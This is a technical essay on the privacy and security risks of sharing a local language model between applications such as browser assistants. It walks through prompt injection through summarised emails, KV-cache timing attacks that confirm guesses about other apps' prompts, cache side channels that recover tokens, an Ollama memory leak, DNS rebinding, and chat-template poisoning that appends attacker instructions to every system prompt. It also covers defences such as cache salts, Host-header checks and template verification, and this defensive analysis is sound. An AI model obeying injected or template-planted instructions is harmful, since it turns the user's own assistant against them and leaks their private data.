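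Denicola was right that the draft has a rule against carrying data between sites, but the argument about prompt injection is weaker. Although the interface gives a stranger no way to write into another application's session, the mail assistant summarises strangers' emails, so its developer's code puts them into prompts. The interface leaves that developer to deal with the danger of injection, and Chromium's own rule about untrusted input is based on the assumption that this danger is real.

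Android's AICore is a system service that explicitly separates the apps using it. According to *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* (Zhang and Couque, 2024), AICore handles each request independently, works for one app at a time and keeps no record of inputs or outputs afterwards. It has no direct access to the internet, so a separate open-source program downloads its models. Google's Android documentation adds that only certain system packages may connect to AICore directly, and that this list can change only with a full system update.

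If AICore works as Google describes, Chrome could pass it prompts from two websites without putting them in a shared context, even though both would come from the same app. Discarding everything after each request makes the service slower, because it has to do the prefill again. The phone prototype by Yin and colleagues got much of its advantage from keeping processed sessions in memory or on disk.

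### What stays on the machine

The main privacy benefit of a local model is that it can summarize a user's email without sending the text to a model provider. Most popular assistants didn't work this way when Vekaria and colleagues audited them. They tested the ten most popular search assistants in Chrome's extension store, which had between 30,000 and 4 million installations each. They ran each assistant in a fresh browser profile and sent its traffic through a program that decrypted and recorded it. With each one, they visited 20 websites, half of which required a login, and asked it to summarize the page and answer a question about it.

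Nine of the ten assistants sent the user's question to their developer's server, which obtained the answer. The tenth, ChatGPT for Google, contacted ChatGPT directly from the browser through the user's own account. The audit classifies this as a client-side design, but the model still ran in the cloud.

The assistants sent much more than the user's question out of the browser. The assistant Harpa collected the full page on all 20 sites. Merlin also collected what the user had typed into forms, including a Social Security number on an IRS page. Some assistants sent medical records from a university health portal to their developers' servers. But none of the ten monitored ordinary scrolling and clicking in the background. Five responded when the user called on them, two responded automatically to web searches, and three did both.

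A local model would remove the reason for many of these transfers, since the developer's server would no longer need the page to produce an answer. It would not stop transfers made for analytics. Merlin sent the user's questions to Google Analytics, and Harpa and MaxAI sent the addresses of visited pages to Mixpanel, another analytics company. The extensions' own code sent this data, which was not needed to produce an answer, and could still send it if the answer came from Gemini Nano.

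Two of the audited assistants protected users better without a local model. Perplexity's extension sent only the address of a page to be summarised, and its server fetched the page. The server wasn't signed in as the user, so it couldn't get private pages. Wiseone asked for consent on each new website. The audit dates from March 2025 and the extensions have probably changed since, but the comparison still shows how much users' protection depends on the developer's choices.

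Zerhoudi and Granitzer (2026), in *In-Browser Agents for Search Assistance*, built a search extension that runs entirely in the browser. A small language model makes suggestions, and a separate statistical model learns the user's search habits from feedback. In a three-week study with 18 participants, the extension made searching measurably more efficient, but the study did not test its resistance to attack. The extension also stores the habits it learns. This data is safe from other assistants while it stays in one extension, but would not be if the extension offered its personalised suggestions to every site that requested them.

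### Whether a built-in model is always local

The Web Machine Learning Community Group doesn't require a browser's built-in model to run on the user's machine. A browser may send the text to its own cloud service and return the answer through the same interface, even if the assistant's developer assumes the model is local. The group sees no significant new privacy risk, because websites can already send any data they hold to the cloud, but it warns developers about this if their pages must not pass certain information to third parties.

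That reasoning works for a site that would otherwise have used a cloud model. It works less well for the mail assistant, whose developer may have promised users that messages stay on their computer. According to Denicola, the designers intended the interface to work the same way wherever the model runs, and had tentatively decided not to reveal the model's location. The developer then has to rely on what the browser maker says. During the W3C review, one participant suggested a stricter rule that would let a browser use a cloud model only if it offered the same privacy as a local one.

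For now, the browser makers say that their models run locally. Microsoft's guide to these interfaces in Edge, *Writing Assistance APIs*, states that the input never leaves the device and that nobody collects it for training. A Google spokesperson quoted by Thurrott likewise said that Gemini Nano serves developers "without sending your data to the cloud".

Google weakened the wording of Chrome's local AI setting in version 148. Up to version 147, the setting described models that run on the device without sending data to Google's servers. Version 148 dropped the part about servers, which heise online confirmed on one of its own computers in May 2026 (*Chrome*). The change is not evidence that Chrome sends prompts to Google, and heise could not establish why Google made it. But a user who reads only the settings page no longer sees the promise about servers.

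The browser can also send the same text to its maker for other purposes. Chrome's Enhanced Protection can share the pages a user visits and the contents of the clipboard with Google's servers to detect scams (Gangwar, 2026, *Chrome can now share your clipboard data with Google servers*). If a user with this feature on has the mail assistant summarise a message locally and then copies the summary, Chrome might still send it to Google. Some of Chrome's own AI features don't use the local model, and they can keep working after the user removes it.

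### No provider keeps a log

A cloud provider can record prompts and answers. This is a privacy risk, because employees, hackers or courts may get access to them. But the provider can also search the records for attacks, warn its customers and block an account that sends thousands of malicious prompts. With a local model, an attacker can test hidden instructions on their own machine until one works, and no provider will see the attempts.

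When the W3C reviewers discussed whether browsers should save anything, one argued that users might want a log, perhaps to find out what had used their computer's resources, and that a complete ban on saving was appropriate only in private browsing. The group's rule would allow such a log if the model can't read it. Websites and other extensions would also have to be blocked from reading it, since it would combine text from sessions that are meant to stay separate.

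An incident may be hard to reconstruct without a record of the prompt and the answer. Suppose the user finds a link they had never seen in a reply the mail assistant drafted. A hidden instruction in an email, a tampered model on the local server or a fault in the extension could have put it there. The text needed to tell these apart is probably gone unless the mail assistant's developer chose to save it on the user's machine.

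## Can one application read what another sends to the shared model?

Neither Chrome's Prompt API nor Ollama has a command for reading another application's conversation. To get the mail assistant's text, another application has to infer it from how the shared system behaves or exploit a bug. It can time the server's answers to learn which text the server has already processed. A program installed on the machine can also monitor how the model uses the processor's caches, and a bug in the server can expose the conversations in its memory.

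### How a fast answer confirms a guess

vLLM recognises text it has already processed by the fingerprints of its 16-token blocks. Each fingerprint also depends on the one before it, which Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, writes as

h₀ = H(block 0)

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, block j)

where H is a hash function, which turns its input into a short code that in practice no other input produces. The chain is needed because a token's keys and values depend on all the text before it. If two prompts differ in their third block, all their fingerprints from that block on differ too, even if the later text is the same. The server can therefore reuse every block up to the first difference and nothing after it.

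The fingerprints depend only on the text, not on which application sent it. In this simplified example, every word is one token and a block holds four tokens. The mail assistant has just sent a prompt that begins with the words in the second column, and the shopping assistant tries two guesses.

| Block | Mail assistant's prompt | Right guess | Wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Draft a polite reply | Draft a polite reply | Draft a polite reply |
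| 1 | to this message from | to this message from | to this message from |
| 2 | Riverside Cancer Clinic about | Riverside Cancer Clinic about | Riverside Dental Clinic about |
| Blocks reused | | 3 | 2 |

The first two blocks are part of the mail assistant's fixed instructions, which the shopping assistant's developer can learn in advance because anyone can install that extension and read its code. The shopping assistant sends these two blocks followed by a guess at the third, and measures how long its own answer takes to begin. If the guess is right, the server skips the prefill for three blocks instead of two, so the first token arrives sooner. Guessing "Riverside Dental Clinic" gives no speedup for the two correct words, because the whole block has to match.

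Addagada measured the time that caching saved on two systems. On an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics processor, a seven-billion-parameter model took 149.6 milliseconds to produce its first token after 2,119 tokens of new text, and 32.8 milliseconds when that text was in the cache. On an Apple M4 running a three-billion-parameter model in Ollama, 781 tokens took 1,861 milliseconds when new and 173 milliseconds when cached.

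If the saving is spread evenly over the tokens, each block of 16 saves about 35 milliseconds on the Apple machine and less than one millisecond on the A100. Prefill is slower on a personal computer, so each correct guess is easier to detect.

*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) compared models with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. The timing gap between cached and new text grew with the size of the model and the length of the shared beginning, and was negligible for the smallest model. It shrank on faster graphics processors and vanished when many requests arrived at once, because time spent waiting in the queue masked the time saved.

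A laptop that handles one request at a time on slow hardware is a good target in this respect. Its model is small, but Addagada's Ollama result suggests that three billion parameters are enough for a clear signal.

### What an attacker can learn by guessing

Testing a guess is much easier than recovering unknown text. A model with a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens allows about 10⁸³ blocks of 16 tokens, too many to try. But many applications fill in a template, so the attacker has to guess only the part that varies. Addagada gives the example of a bank's assistant whose prompt asks for the transactions of a certain account. An eight-digit account number has 10⁸ possible values, and checking whether the cache holds a prompt about one particular account takes a single request.

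The mail assistant's prompt might consist of its instructions, the sender's name and the message, in that order. The shopping assistant, using a list of 200 clinics, could find out in at most 200 guesses whether any of them had written to the user recently. It could not get the message itself this way unless the message was a standard letter with only a name or date to guess.

SGLang, another widely used model server, makes guessing easier because it keeps earlier prompts in a tree and matches new ones against them token by token. An attacker can therefore extend a correct guess one token at a time.

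*Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) collects the results of earlier attacks on servers with many users. PromptPeek recovered 95 to 99 percent of its targets, depending on how much of the prompt the attacker already knew, and needed 148 to 306 requests per token. EarlyBird succeeded 89 percent of the time with about 113 requests per token. Addagada points out that such figures are hard to compare because some attacks pick the right prompt from a list and others reconstruct it.

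In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) ran three attacks on the same server software, SGLang. EarlyBird had to find the first token of a private name or term among 467 candidates. InputSnatch had to find both a person's name and their medical condition, with 500 possibilities for each. OptiLeak had to find a sensitive token by sending up to 50 guesses at once and watching the order of the replies, since SGLang prioritises requests with the longest cached beginning. The table shows each attack's success rate when the server had no defence and the attacker could make up to 10,000 guesses.

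| Model | EarlyBird | InputSnatch | OptiLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-14B | 92.4% | 59.4% | 68.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.4% | 34.2% | 81.8% |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 6.2% | 0.0% | 67.6% |

On the smallest model, the timing difference was almost too small to use, but the order of the replies still revealed the token two times out of three. Using a small model therefore doesn't prevent the leak on a server that reorders its queue this way.

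Some services also store finished answers and return them when somebody asks a similar question. A stored answer saves the whole computation, not just part of the prefill, so the leak is larger. In Yan and Zhang's tests of such a cache, an attacker could tell whether anyone had asked about a given medical topic with 99.2 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Adding such a cache to a model that serves several applications would be risky.

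Some properties of a personal machine also make guessing harder. The attacker's own guesses enter the cache, so repeating a guess to get a better measurement produces a fast answer whether or not the guess was right. If the server keeps only a few recent conversations, a wrong guess may also overwrite the conversation the attacker wanted to test. The shopping assistant might then get only one or two attempts for each message the user opens.

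### Do local models reuse caches between applications?

Ollama reuses work from an earlier request, whichever program sent it. Addagada measured the time this saves and found it easy to detect from outside. A leak is therefore very plausible in Ollama, but Addagada did not show one local application recovering another's text. The measurements used requests from a single client, and the paper's attack success rates come from a simulation.

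It is unclear whether Chrome keeps a separate cache for every session or shares cached work between sessions whose prompts begin with the same text. The Prompt API would look the same to developers in both cases. Chromium's developers are at least aware of the problem, since they write in their guidelines that they expect some leakage through side channels.

If Android's AICore works as Google describes, it should be safe from this attack because it keeps nothing after a request that a later request could match. The phone service that Yin and colleagues proposed would be more exposed because it could reuse cached work between apps.

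### Separate caches and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to give each user or application its own fingerprints. vLLM offers a setting for this called `cache_salt`, which its developers introduced in response to a timing leak catalogued as CVE-2025-46570. The server mixes a secret value, the salt, into the first fingerprint:

h₀ = H(salt, block 0)

Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so the salt changes all of them. Two applications with different salts never match each other's entries, even if they send the same text, but each can still reuse its own. In Addagada's test, a salted fingerprint took 1.3 microseconds longer to compute than a plain one.

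The main drawback of separate caches is that the server can't reuse one user's cached work for another. Thousands of users of a cloud service may send prompts that begin with the same long instructions, which the server then has to process again for each user. Chu and colleagues found that this delayed the first token by 2.3 to 8.9 percent for a model with 13 billion parameters and by 8.3 to 38.9 percent for one with 70 billion. Yan and Zhang measured a delay of 44 to 46 percent with a 14-billion-parameter model.

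Several research groups have tried to keep some of the sharing:

- **SafeKV**, by Chu and colleagues, treats every block as private until a background check finds nothing sensitive in it. Simple rules catch things like phone numbers, a small model screens the rest, and a larger model decides the doubtful cases. Compared with full separation, SafeKV reduced the delay by up to 40.58 percent and served up to 2.66 times as many requests. Its weakness is misclassification. When Yan and Zhang tested it, EarlyBird still succeeded up to 2 percent of the time.

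- **CacheSolidarity**, by Pennas and colleagues, ignores what the text says. It watches for beginnings that several users share in a suspicious way and stops others from reusing what follows. It does this only when the timing difference is large enough to exploit. It allowed up to 70 percent more reuse than full separation and cut latency by up to 30 percent.

- **Mirage**, by Yan and Zhang, counts how many different continuations someone tries after the same sensitive beginning. The first gets a normal answer. A second in quick succession makes Mirage delay the replies, so that a cached prompt looks like a new one, and shuffle their order. A sensitive request to Llama-3-8B took 150 milliseconds normally and 418 during an attack. None of the three attacks in the table then succeeded more than 0.4 percent of the time.

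Most of this effort is unnecessary on a user's own machine. The mail assistant and the shopping assistant come from different developers and have different system prompts, so their fingerprints differ almost from the first block and there is hardly any work to share. Giving each its own cache would require almost no extra computation and would preserve the reuse that matters to the user, which is between the turns of a single conversation.

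The difficulty is telling the applications apart. Chrome can identify which origin or extension is calling the model and could derive a salt from that. Ollama doesn't require a password by default, so it can't reliably distinguish one native program from another.

The mail assistant's developer could get much the same protection without changing the server. Addagada notes that if prompts differ near the beginning, there is little left to match. The extension could therefore generate a long random string when the user installs it, keep it in its own storage and put it at the start of every system prompt. The shopping assistant can't guess the string, so its copies of the mail assistant's prompt would never match. Clearing the cache at the end of each session is less effective. In Addagada's simulation, an attacker still succeeded in 19.5 percent of trials with one method and 9.8 percent with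 another.

### Watching the model read its own file

The timing attacks need a server that reuses its KV cache. A program on the same machine can also spy on another through the processor's caches, small memories that hold recently used data and can be read much faster than main memory. A program can't look at another program's data there, but it can time its own reads. If two programs share a piece of memory and it loads unusually fast for one of them, the other has probably just used it.

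Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, applied this to the step in which a model looks up its tokens. Every model has an embedding table, with one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. To process a token, the model reads that token's row, so anyone who knows which row was read also knows the token. This applies to the output as well as the input, because the model processes each token it generates before producing the next.

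The table is part of the model file. To save time and memory, programs such as llama.cpp, which Ollama and many others build on, map the file into memory instead of copying it. If a second program maps the same file, the operating system lets both use the same physical memory. A spy program can then remove rows of the table from the processor's cache and check which ones the first program loads again. The spy program needs no special privileges, and because it sends nothing to the model, the server's records would show nothing unusual.

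The spy sees a noisy signal, with some tokens missing and others that the model never read. The output is easier to clean up because a model produces tokens at a steady pace. An unusually long gap suggests a missing token, and a token that appears too soon after the last is probably false. Gao and colleagues trained a language model on artificial examples of such errors, so they needed no recordings from the victim's machine.

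The prompt is harder to recover than the answer because the model processes the prompt's tokens almost simultaneously during prefill. The spy learns roughly which tokens were in the prompt but not their order. A second language model then puts them in order, using the recovered answer as a guide.

Gao and colleagues tested five models with questions and instructions from five datasets. The recovered output had an average edit distance of 5.2 percent from the original, so correcting it would require changing about one character in twenty. For the recovered input, the average was 17.3 percent.

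How accurately the input is recovered depends heavily on its length. On the dataset with the longest prompts, about 180 to 210 tokens, the edit distance was around two-thirds, and the recovered text had only a little over half the right words. Many emails are at least that long, so an application spying on the mail assistant would probably get the drafted reply almost word for word, but a garbled version of the email it answers.

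The similarity score that Gao and colleagues use to compare reconstructions with the originals is a poor measure of how well the spy can read the input itself. They stress that even the worst reconstructions had nearly the same meaning as the originals, scoring at least 92 percent. But when they withheld everything the spy had seen of the input and let the language model guess the question from the answer alone, the score was still 91.5 percent, compared with 96.9 percent when it had both. Answers often repeat the question, so most of the meaning leaks through the output, which is still a privacy problem for the user.

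The attack worked on all ten programs tested, including Ollama and LM Studio, when they ran models on the main processor. It also worked on nine of them when a graphics processor did most of the computation, because by default they still ran the embedding lookup on the main processor. The tenth ran the lookup on the graphics processor, where the spy couldn't observe it.

A server can prevent the attack by making a private copy of the model instead of mapping the file. In llama.cpp, this slowed loading by 17 percent, and running two or more copies of the program took nearly 32 percent more memory. A private copy also fails to prevent the attack if the operating system automatically merges identical memory to save space. Gao and colleagues prefer a rule about which programs may share the model file's memory, but none of the programs they studied had one. Intel has a feature that divides up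 the cache, mainly on server processors.

This leak could occur even if the mail assistant were the only application on the machine that used the model, because a spy program could still open the model file and watch.

### Watching tokens turn into text

Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, attacked a later step, in which a program called the detokenizer looks up the text for each token number the model produces. The detokenizer runs on the main processor even if the graphics processor does everything else. The researchers argue that this makes it a better target, because the embedding attack fails when the whole model fits in graphics memory. Gao and colleagues' success with nine programs suggests that the embedding attack is also fairly general, at least with default settings.

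The detokenizer's table is not in shared memory, so the spy can't time access to its entries directly. Instead, the spy fills the smallest and fastest cache of a processor core with its own data, waits for the lookup, and checks which sections of the cache the lookup has overwritten. The cache has only 64 sections, and Phi-3-mini has about 32,000 tokens, so each section corresponds to 500 tokens on average. For Llama 3, the average is 2,000.

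A single observation identifies the right token less than 1 percent of the time. A sequence of observations is more informative, because only some sequences of tokens make sensible sentences. Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to find a likely sentence for each sequence of observations.

This attack needs more preparation. The spy has to run on the same processor core as the server, which is possible on the many processors that let two programs share a core. It also has to learn how this server arranges its table, by sending prompts and recording the cache while it receives the answers. This takes about 250 prompts and six minutes if the prompts are specially written, or some 7,650 prompts and three hours if they look like ordinary questions. The spy has to start over whenever the server restarts.

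Sharing the model therefore gives the spy a direct way to collect these examples, which it would not have if the server answered only the mail assistant.

The table shows how often Weiss and colleagues recovered the meaning of the first 32 tokens of an answer, using general conversations from the UltraChat dataset.

| Setting | Phi-3-mini | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop with 11th-generation Intel processor | 61.55% | 44.52% |
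| Laptop with older Intel processor | 57.51% | 39.71% |
| 13th-generation Intel processor | 38.40% | 31.97% |
| Live OpenClaw agent | 30.12% | Not tested |

The last row reports the most realistic test. In the other tests, the team recorded cache activity while the detokenizer looked up individual tokens, then matched the recordings to existing texts. In this one, they spied on OpenClaw, a popular agent that can run on a user's own machine, while it answered real prompts. The success rate fell to about half that of the matching controlled test, partly because the timing was less regular. The attack also worked less well on the 13th-generation processor than on the older ones. Newer processors load data before a program requests it, which disturbs the measurements.

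Success rates were higher for whole answers than for opening segments, rising from 61.55 to 87.42 percent for Phi-3-mini on the desktop. They were often higher still for code and medical answers, presumably because the wording of those answers is more predictable.

But an attack counted as a "success" if another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged the recovered text equivalent to the original, and the standard was sometimes loose. In one supposed success, a sentence about the shared symptoms of fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome had become one about cyanobacteria and fungi. An attacker looking for the user's diagnosis would not have found it. Other reconstructions were perfect, so the attack can work, but the percentages probably overstate how often it would reveal a particular secret.

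Turning off the feature that lets two programs share a core stops the attack, but can slow the processor by 25 to 35 percent. The server could also periodically rearrange its table or restart, which would force the spy to repeat its preparation. It could combine either measure with a limit on unfamiliar clients, because the spy has to send prompts to prepare.

### Native programs and web pages

Both processor-cache attacks require a native program on the user's machine. They depend on instructions that clear parts of the cache and on very precise timing. Gao and colleagues' spy program also has to open the model file, and Weiss and colleagues' has to choose which core it runs on. Neither a web page nor an ordinary browser extension can do these things. The shopping assistant's extension would need a companion program, like those extensions use to reach models outside the browser.

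A malicious native program often has easier options than a cache attack. On many desktop systems it can record the screen or read any file the user can read, which may include the mail assistant's saved conversations. The cache attacks matter most where the operating system confines each app to its own files. Gao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide the spying code in a harmless-looking app and distribute it through the Microsoft Store. Neither team tested a model built into a browser.

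Web pages can observe some hardware activity, but in much less detail. In *WebGPU-SPY*, Ferguson, Wilson and Naghibijouybari (2024) built a page that uses WebGPU to monitor the cache of an Intel graphics processor while the browser draws another page. Browsers had already made their clocks less precise to prevent attacks of this kind, so the page built its own clock from programs running on the graphics processor. It then measured how much of its data the other page pushed out of the cache. From these measurements, Ferguson and colleagues identified which of 100 popular websites the browser was loading, with 90 percent precision.

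The attack identified websites rather than reading text, and it did not involve a language model. Identifying one site out of 100 takes less than seven bits of information, while a single token from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 15. A model running on the same graphics processor would also leave traces in the processor's cache, and a web page might be able to tell that the model was busy. Recovering the words of an email would require far finer measurements than this attack made.

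### When the server exposes its memory

A memory error can let an attacker read conversations directly, without having to interpret clues as in timing and cache attacks. *Bleeding Llama*, an advisory published by the security company Cyera on May 5, 2026, describes such an error in Ollama.

Ollama lets its clients upload a model file and create a new model from it, for example with fewer bits per weight. The file records how much data each part contains, and Ollama relied on that figure. If the figure was too high, Ollama read past the end of the uploaded data into other parts of its memory and wrote what was there into the new model. The attacker could then have Ollama send this model to their own server, using a function meant for publishing models. None of these steps required a password.

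According to Cyera, the stolen data could include the system prompts of running models, users' messages, "conversation history across all users", and passwords and keys for other services. The attacker could not choose a particular conversation, because the contents depended on what was next to the uploaded data in memory. But they did not have to guess anything or run a program on the victim's machine. Red Hat's security database entry, *CVE-2026-7482*, also lists user conversations among the data at risk.

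The flaw has a severity score of 9.1 out of 10. It affects versions of Ollama before 0.17.1, according to the official description quoted in The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026). The corrected version compares the size stated in the file with the amount of data received. Two weeks before Cyera's advisory, CERT/CC's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) had described a very similar error in the same part of Ollama. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, listed it under a different number, CVE-2026-5757. The two descriptions overlap so much that they may concern the same mistake.

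Cyera counted about 300,000 Ollama servers that anyone on the internet could reach, and wrote that Ollama accepts connections from the whole network by default. But Weiss and colleagues write that it accepts connections only from the same machine by default, which is how it normally runs on a personal computer. Cyera may have had server installations in mind.

The usual desktop setup protected users from strangers on the internet, but not necessarily from the shopping assistant. If a user had connected that extension to Ollama, it had access to the interface that the attack used, although it only needed to ask the model about prices. It could have uploaded a faulty file and received parts of the mail assistant's conversations.

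Websites and extensions can't supply a model file to Chrome, so they can't attack its built-in model in the same way. Chrome's model service may still have memory errors, and it processes text from many sources.

Salts and separate sessions would not have helped against the Ollama flaw. They determine which cache entries the server reuses, but all the entries remain in one process's memory, and the faulty code could read any of it. Running a separate server for each assistant would have protected the mail. The two servers would not necessarily need twice the memory for weights, because both can map the same model file when they run on the main processor. The same mapping lets Gao and colleagues' spy program detect which tokens the model reads, so the user would still have to prevent other programs from accessing the file.

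## Can one compromise reach every application that uses the model?

The mail assistant and the shopping assistant have separate conversations, but they use the same model and settings. An attacker who alters the model or the settings can change the answers of both assistants. An attacker who can't alter either may still find a text that the model handles badly, and that text may work against every assistant that uses the model. Access controls on the software that runs the model can prevent tampering, but they don't fix weaknesses in the model.

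### Why a website can reach a local model server

Ollama normally accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, according to an entry in GitLab's security advisory database. This blocks other computers but not the websites a user visits, because their scripts run in a browser on the same machine. A malicious page can make the browser send a request to localhost. Since Ollama requires no password, it must accept or reject each request based on the request alone.

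The browser sets a request's Origin header to the origin of the page that made it, and the Host header to the name and port in the address the page used. Scripts can't change either header, so a server can refuse requests from unfamiliar origins and use CORS to decide which pages may read its replies.

In *Private by Design or Exposed by Default?*, Duma (2025) tested 14 programs for running or using local models, nearly all with default settings. In eight of them, a malicious web page could list the installed models and send prompts. Llama.cpp, Llamafile and vLLM let any website do this directly, within two seconds of the page loading. Attacking the other five required DNS rebinding, which took 7 to 15 seconds.

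Such access doesn't always endanger other applications. In vLLM and LM Studio, Duma's page could use the model but not change it. In LocalAI and Text Generation WebUI, it could also install and load models. In llama.cpp, it could manipulate adapters, but only if the user had started the server with certain extra options. After such a change, another application using the same server might get its answers from a model the attacker had chosen.

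Open WebUI and AnythingLLM withstood the attacks because they require a login or a secret key. Msty, which passes its requests to an Ollama server, withstood them because Ollama had already fixed a rebinding flaw.

### How DNS rebinding defeats the same-origin policy

Computers find each other by numerical addresses, and the domain name system (DNS) translates domain names into those addresses. The owner of a domain controls the translation and can change it at any time. An origin includes the domain name but not the numerical address, so a page keeps its origin even if the name starts to point to a different computer.

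Suppose an attacker owns attacker.example and serves a page there on port 11434, the port Ollama uses. The attacker's DNS server first returns the address of the attacker's machine, with a short expiry time. After the page loads, the DNS server changes its answer to 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to reach itself. The page's script then sends another request to attacker.example.

| | When the page loads | A few seconds later |
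|---|---|---|
| Address the page uses | http://attacker.example:11434 | http://attacker.example:11434 |
| Numerical address from DNS | The attacker's server | 127.0.0.1 |
| Program that answers | The attacker's web server | Ollama on the user's machine |

The scheme, host and port are the same both times, so the browser lets the script read Ollama's reply as if it came from the attacker's own site. The page can't use https for this, because Ollama answers over plain http and a different scheme would mean a different origin.

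The local server can still detect the attack, because the Host header contains attacker.example instead of the usual localhost. In *Technical Advisory*, a report for the security company NCC Group, Doussot (2024) recommends that servers reject any request whose Host header isn't on a short list of local names, and that servers listening on a network require authentication.

### Three ways into Ollama

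Ollama did not check the Host header when Doussot examined it in March 2024. Rebinding took as little as three seconds and gave a web page full access to Ollama's interface, including the functions for creating and deleting models. Doussot used this access to steal files. Ollama could build a model from parts on the user's disk, and it did not check whether a file named as an adapter was one. A page could therefore have Ollama pack a private file into a model and send it to the attacker. Attackers could later use the same two functions, creating and sending models, to exploit the memory leak CVE-2026-7482.

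Ollama's developers added a fix to the public code on the day Doussot reported the flaw, and released it six days later.

The second flaw was in a desktop app that Ollama had introduced a few weeks earlier. Chris Moberly, a security manager at GitLab, found that the separate local web service used by the app's chat window applied CORS incorrectly. According to Red Hot Cyber's *A critical bug in Ollama allows for model replacement attacks* (2025), a malicious page could try about 25,000 ports until it found the service. It could then change the app's settings with a simple request, which browsers send without a preflight.

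The new settings directed the app's traffic to the attacker's server, which could read the user's messages and rewrite the answers. The attack did not require DNS rebinding or a click. But the flaw did not affect the core interface that other programs use, so a browser assistant that sent its prompts straight to Ollama was probably safe. Ollama released a fix within an hour. Most users got it by restarting the app, but those who installed Ollama through the package manager Homebrew had to update it themselves.

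The third flaw came from NemoClaw, an NVIDIA tool that sets up the OpenClaw agent in a sandbox and can connect it to a local model. The sandbox runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own network, so the agent can't reach a server that listens only on the host machine's localhost. NemoClaw got around this by making Ollama listen on all of the machine's network addresses, according to *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026), a report for Oasis Security.

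This setting turned off the defence that Ollama had added after Doussot's report. Ollama checks the Host header only when it listens solely on localhost, presumably because other computers may reach a networked server by many names. The remaining check, on the Origin header, accepts a request if Origin and Host match. After rebinding, both contained the attacker's domain, so Ollama treated the malicious page as its own.

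Any device on the same network could send the server commands without using a browser. The installer displayed the message "Using Ollama on localhost:11434", which could easily lead users to think the server was closed to the network.

| Flaw | Affected versions | Fix | What a web page could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-28224 | Ollama before 0.1.29 | 0.1.29, March 2024 | Any model on the server |
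| Ollama Desktop flaw | Ollama Desktop 0.10.0 | 0.10.1, July 2025 | The desktop app's settings |
| CVE-2026-65105 | NemoClaw with Ollama, before 0.0.35 | 0.0.35 on macOS and Linux; only a warning on Windows as of August 2026 | Any model on the server |

The NemoClaw versions in the table come from Luz, as quoted in The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026). NVIDIA's bulletin lists only Linux versions up to 0.0.25, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026). Users of the versions in between should follow Luz's account and update. On most systems, NemoClaw now keeps Ollama on localhost, behind a relay program that requires a secret token. In August, one Windows setup still had Ollama listening on all addresses without a password.

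NVIDIA's severity score of 8.1 out of 10 is probably too low. The official record, reproduced in stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw*, lists "none" for the flaw's effect on integrity, meaning an attacker's ability to alter data. But Itach and Luz altered the model's chat template. The standard formula gives 8.8 if integrity is rated "high" and everything else stays the same.

### How one template affects every application

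Itach and Luz first tried giving the model a malicious default system prompt. This worked when a user typed questions directly into Ollama, but OpenClaw sends its own system prompt, which replaces the default. They then added a line to the chat template, which Ollama applies to an application's messages after receiving them. The line put the attacker's text after every system message.

If the mail assistant and the shopping assistant used this model, each would send its usual system prompt. In both sessions, the model would receive the developer's instructions followed by the attacker's sentence, which could order it to recommend a certain shop or leave out security warnings. Instructions hidden in a web page work only if the model treats them as a legitimate request, whereas this sentence is already in the system prompt, which model makers train their models to follow.

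The change persists from one conversation to the next, and the model keeps its name, size and abilities. The change affects only applications that use the altered model, but the attacker could alter the server's other models in the same way, since the access covers the whole server.

The only evidence for this is a demonstration in which Itach and Luz sent OpenClaw a simple prompt, opened the malicious page in a browser and sent the prompt again. The second answer contained a marker specified in the hidden instruction. They suggest that an attacker could also make the agent write insecure code or send out private files, but they did not measure how often a model would follow such instructions. The sandbox limits what a hijacked agent can do to the machine, but it does not stop the agent from misusing accounts and tools that the user has connected to it.

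Luz says in Expert Insights' *NVIDIA NemoClaw AI Agent Flaw Lets a Single Web Page Hijack* (2026) that the change is "one layer beneath anything a guardrail or an operator can see". This is true in ordinary use, because an application never receives the finished prompt. But Ollama has a function that returns a model's template, and the attack uses it to copy the original. An assistant could call the same function, compare the template with one its developer had approved, and refuse to run if they differed. This check would catch an altered template but not altered weights.

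Updating NemoClaw closes the route the attacker used, but probably doesn't repair a template that someone has already changed. A user who suspects tampering should delete the model and download it again.

An attacker with this access could also install a model with a backdoor, a behaviour hidden in the weights during training and triggered by certain words. Neither Duma nor Itach and Luz tested such a model. Duma came closest by manipulating llama.cpp's adapters, but showed only that a page could reach them, not that a malicious adapter would fool anyone. Altering the template is much easier, since it needs no training and leaves the model's abilities intact. A backdoor would suit an attacker who publishes a model and waits for people to download it, because users can read a template but can't tell from the weights what a model will do.

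As of late August 2026, nobody had reported an attack that used the NemoClaw flaw. Attackers do probe Ollama's functions for downloading and publishing models, according to Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon*. The attempts Zenity describes were meant to make the server contact other addresses, not to change its models.

### Do browsers now block these requests?

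Chrome and Firefox now require permission before a public website can contact programs on the user's machine. Chrome introduced this restriction in version 142 (Chromestatus, *Intent to Extend Experiment*). The restriction also applies in Edge and other browsers built on Chromium. Visualware (2026), a company whose network tests depend on such connections, says that Chrome 147 extended it in April 2026 to WebSockets, which keep a connection open for messages in both directions.

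CyberInsider reports that Firefox turned on a similar protection for desktop users in version 153, released on July 21, 2026. Mozilla (2026) extended the protection to WebSockets in the test version of Firefox 154. Safari had no such restriction in the spring of 2026, although Apple has said it intends to support one.

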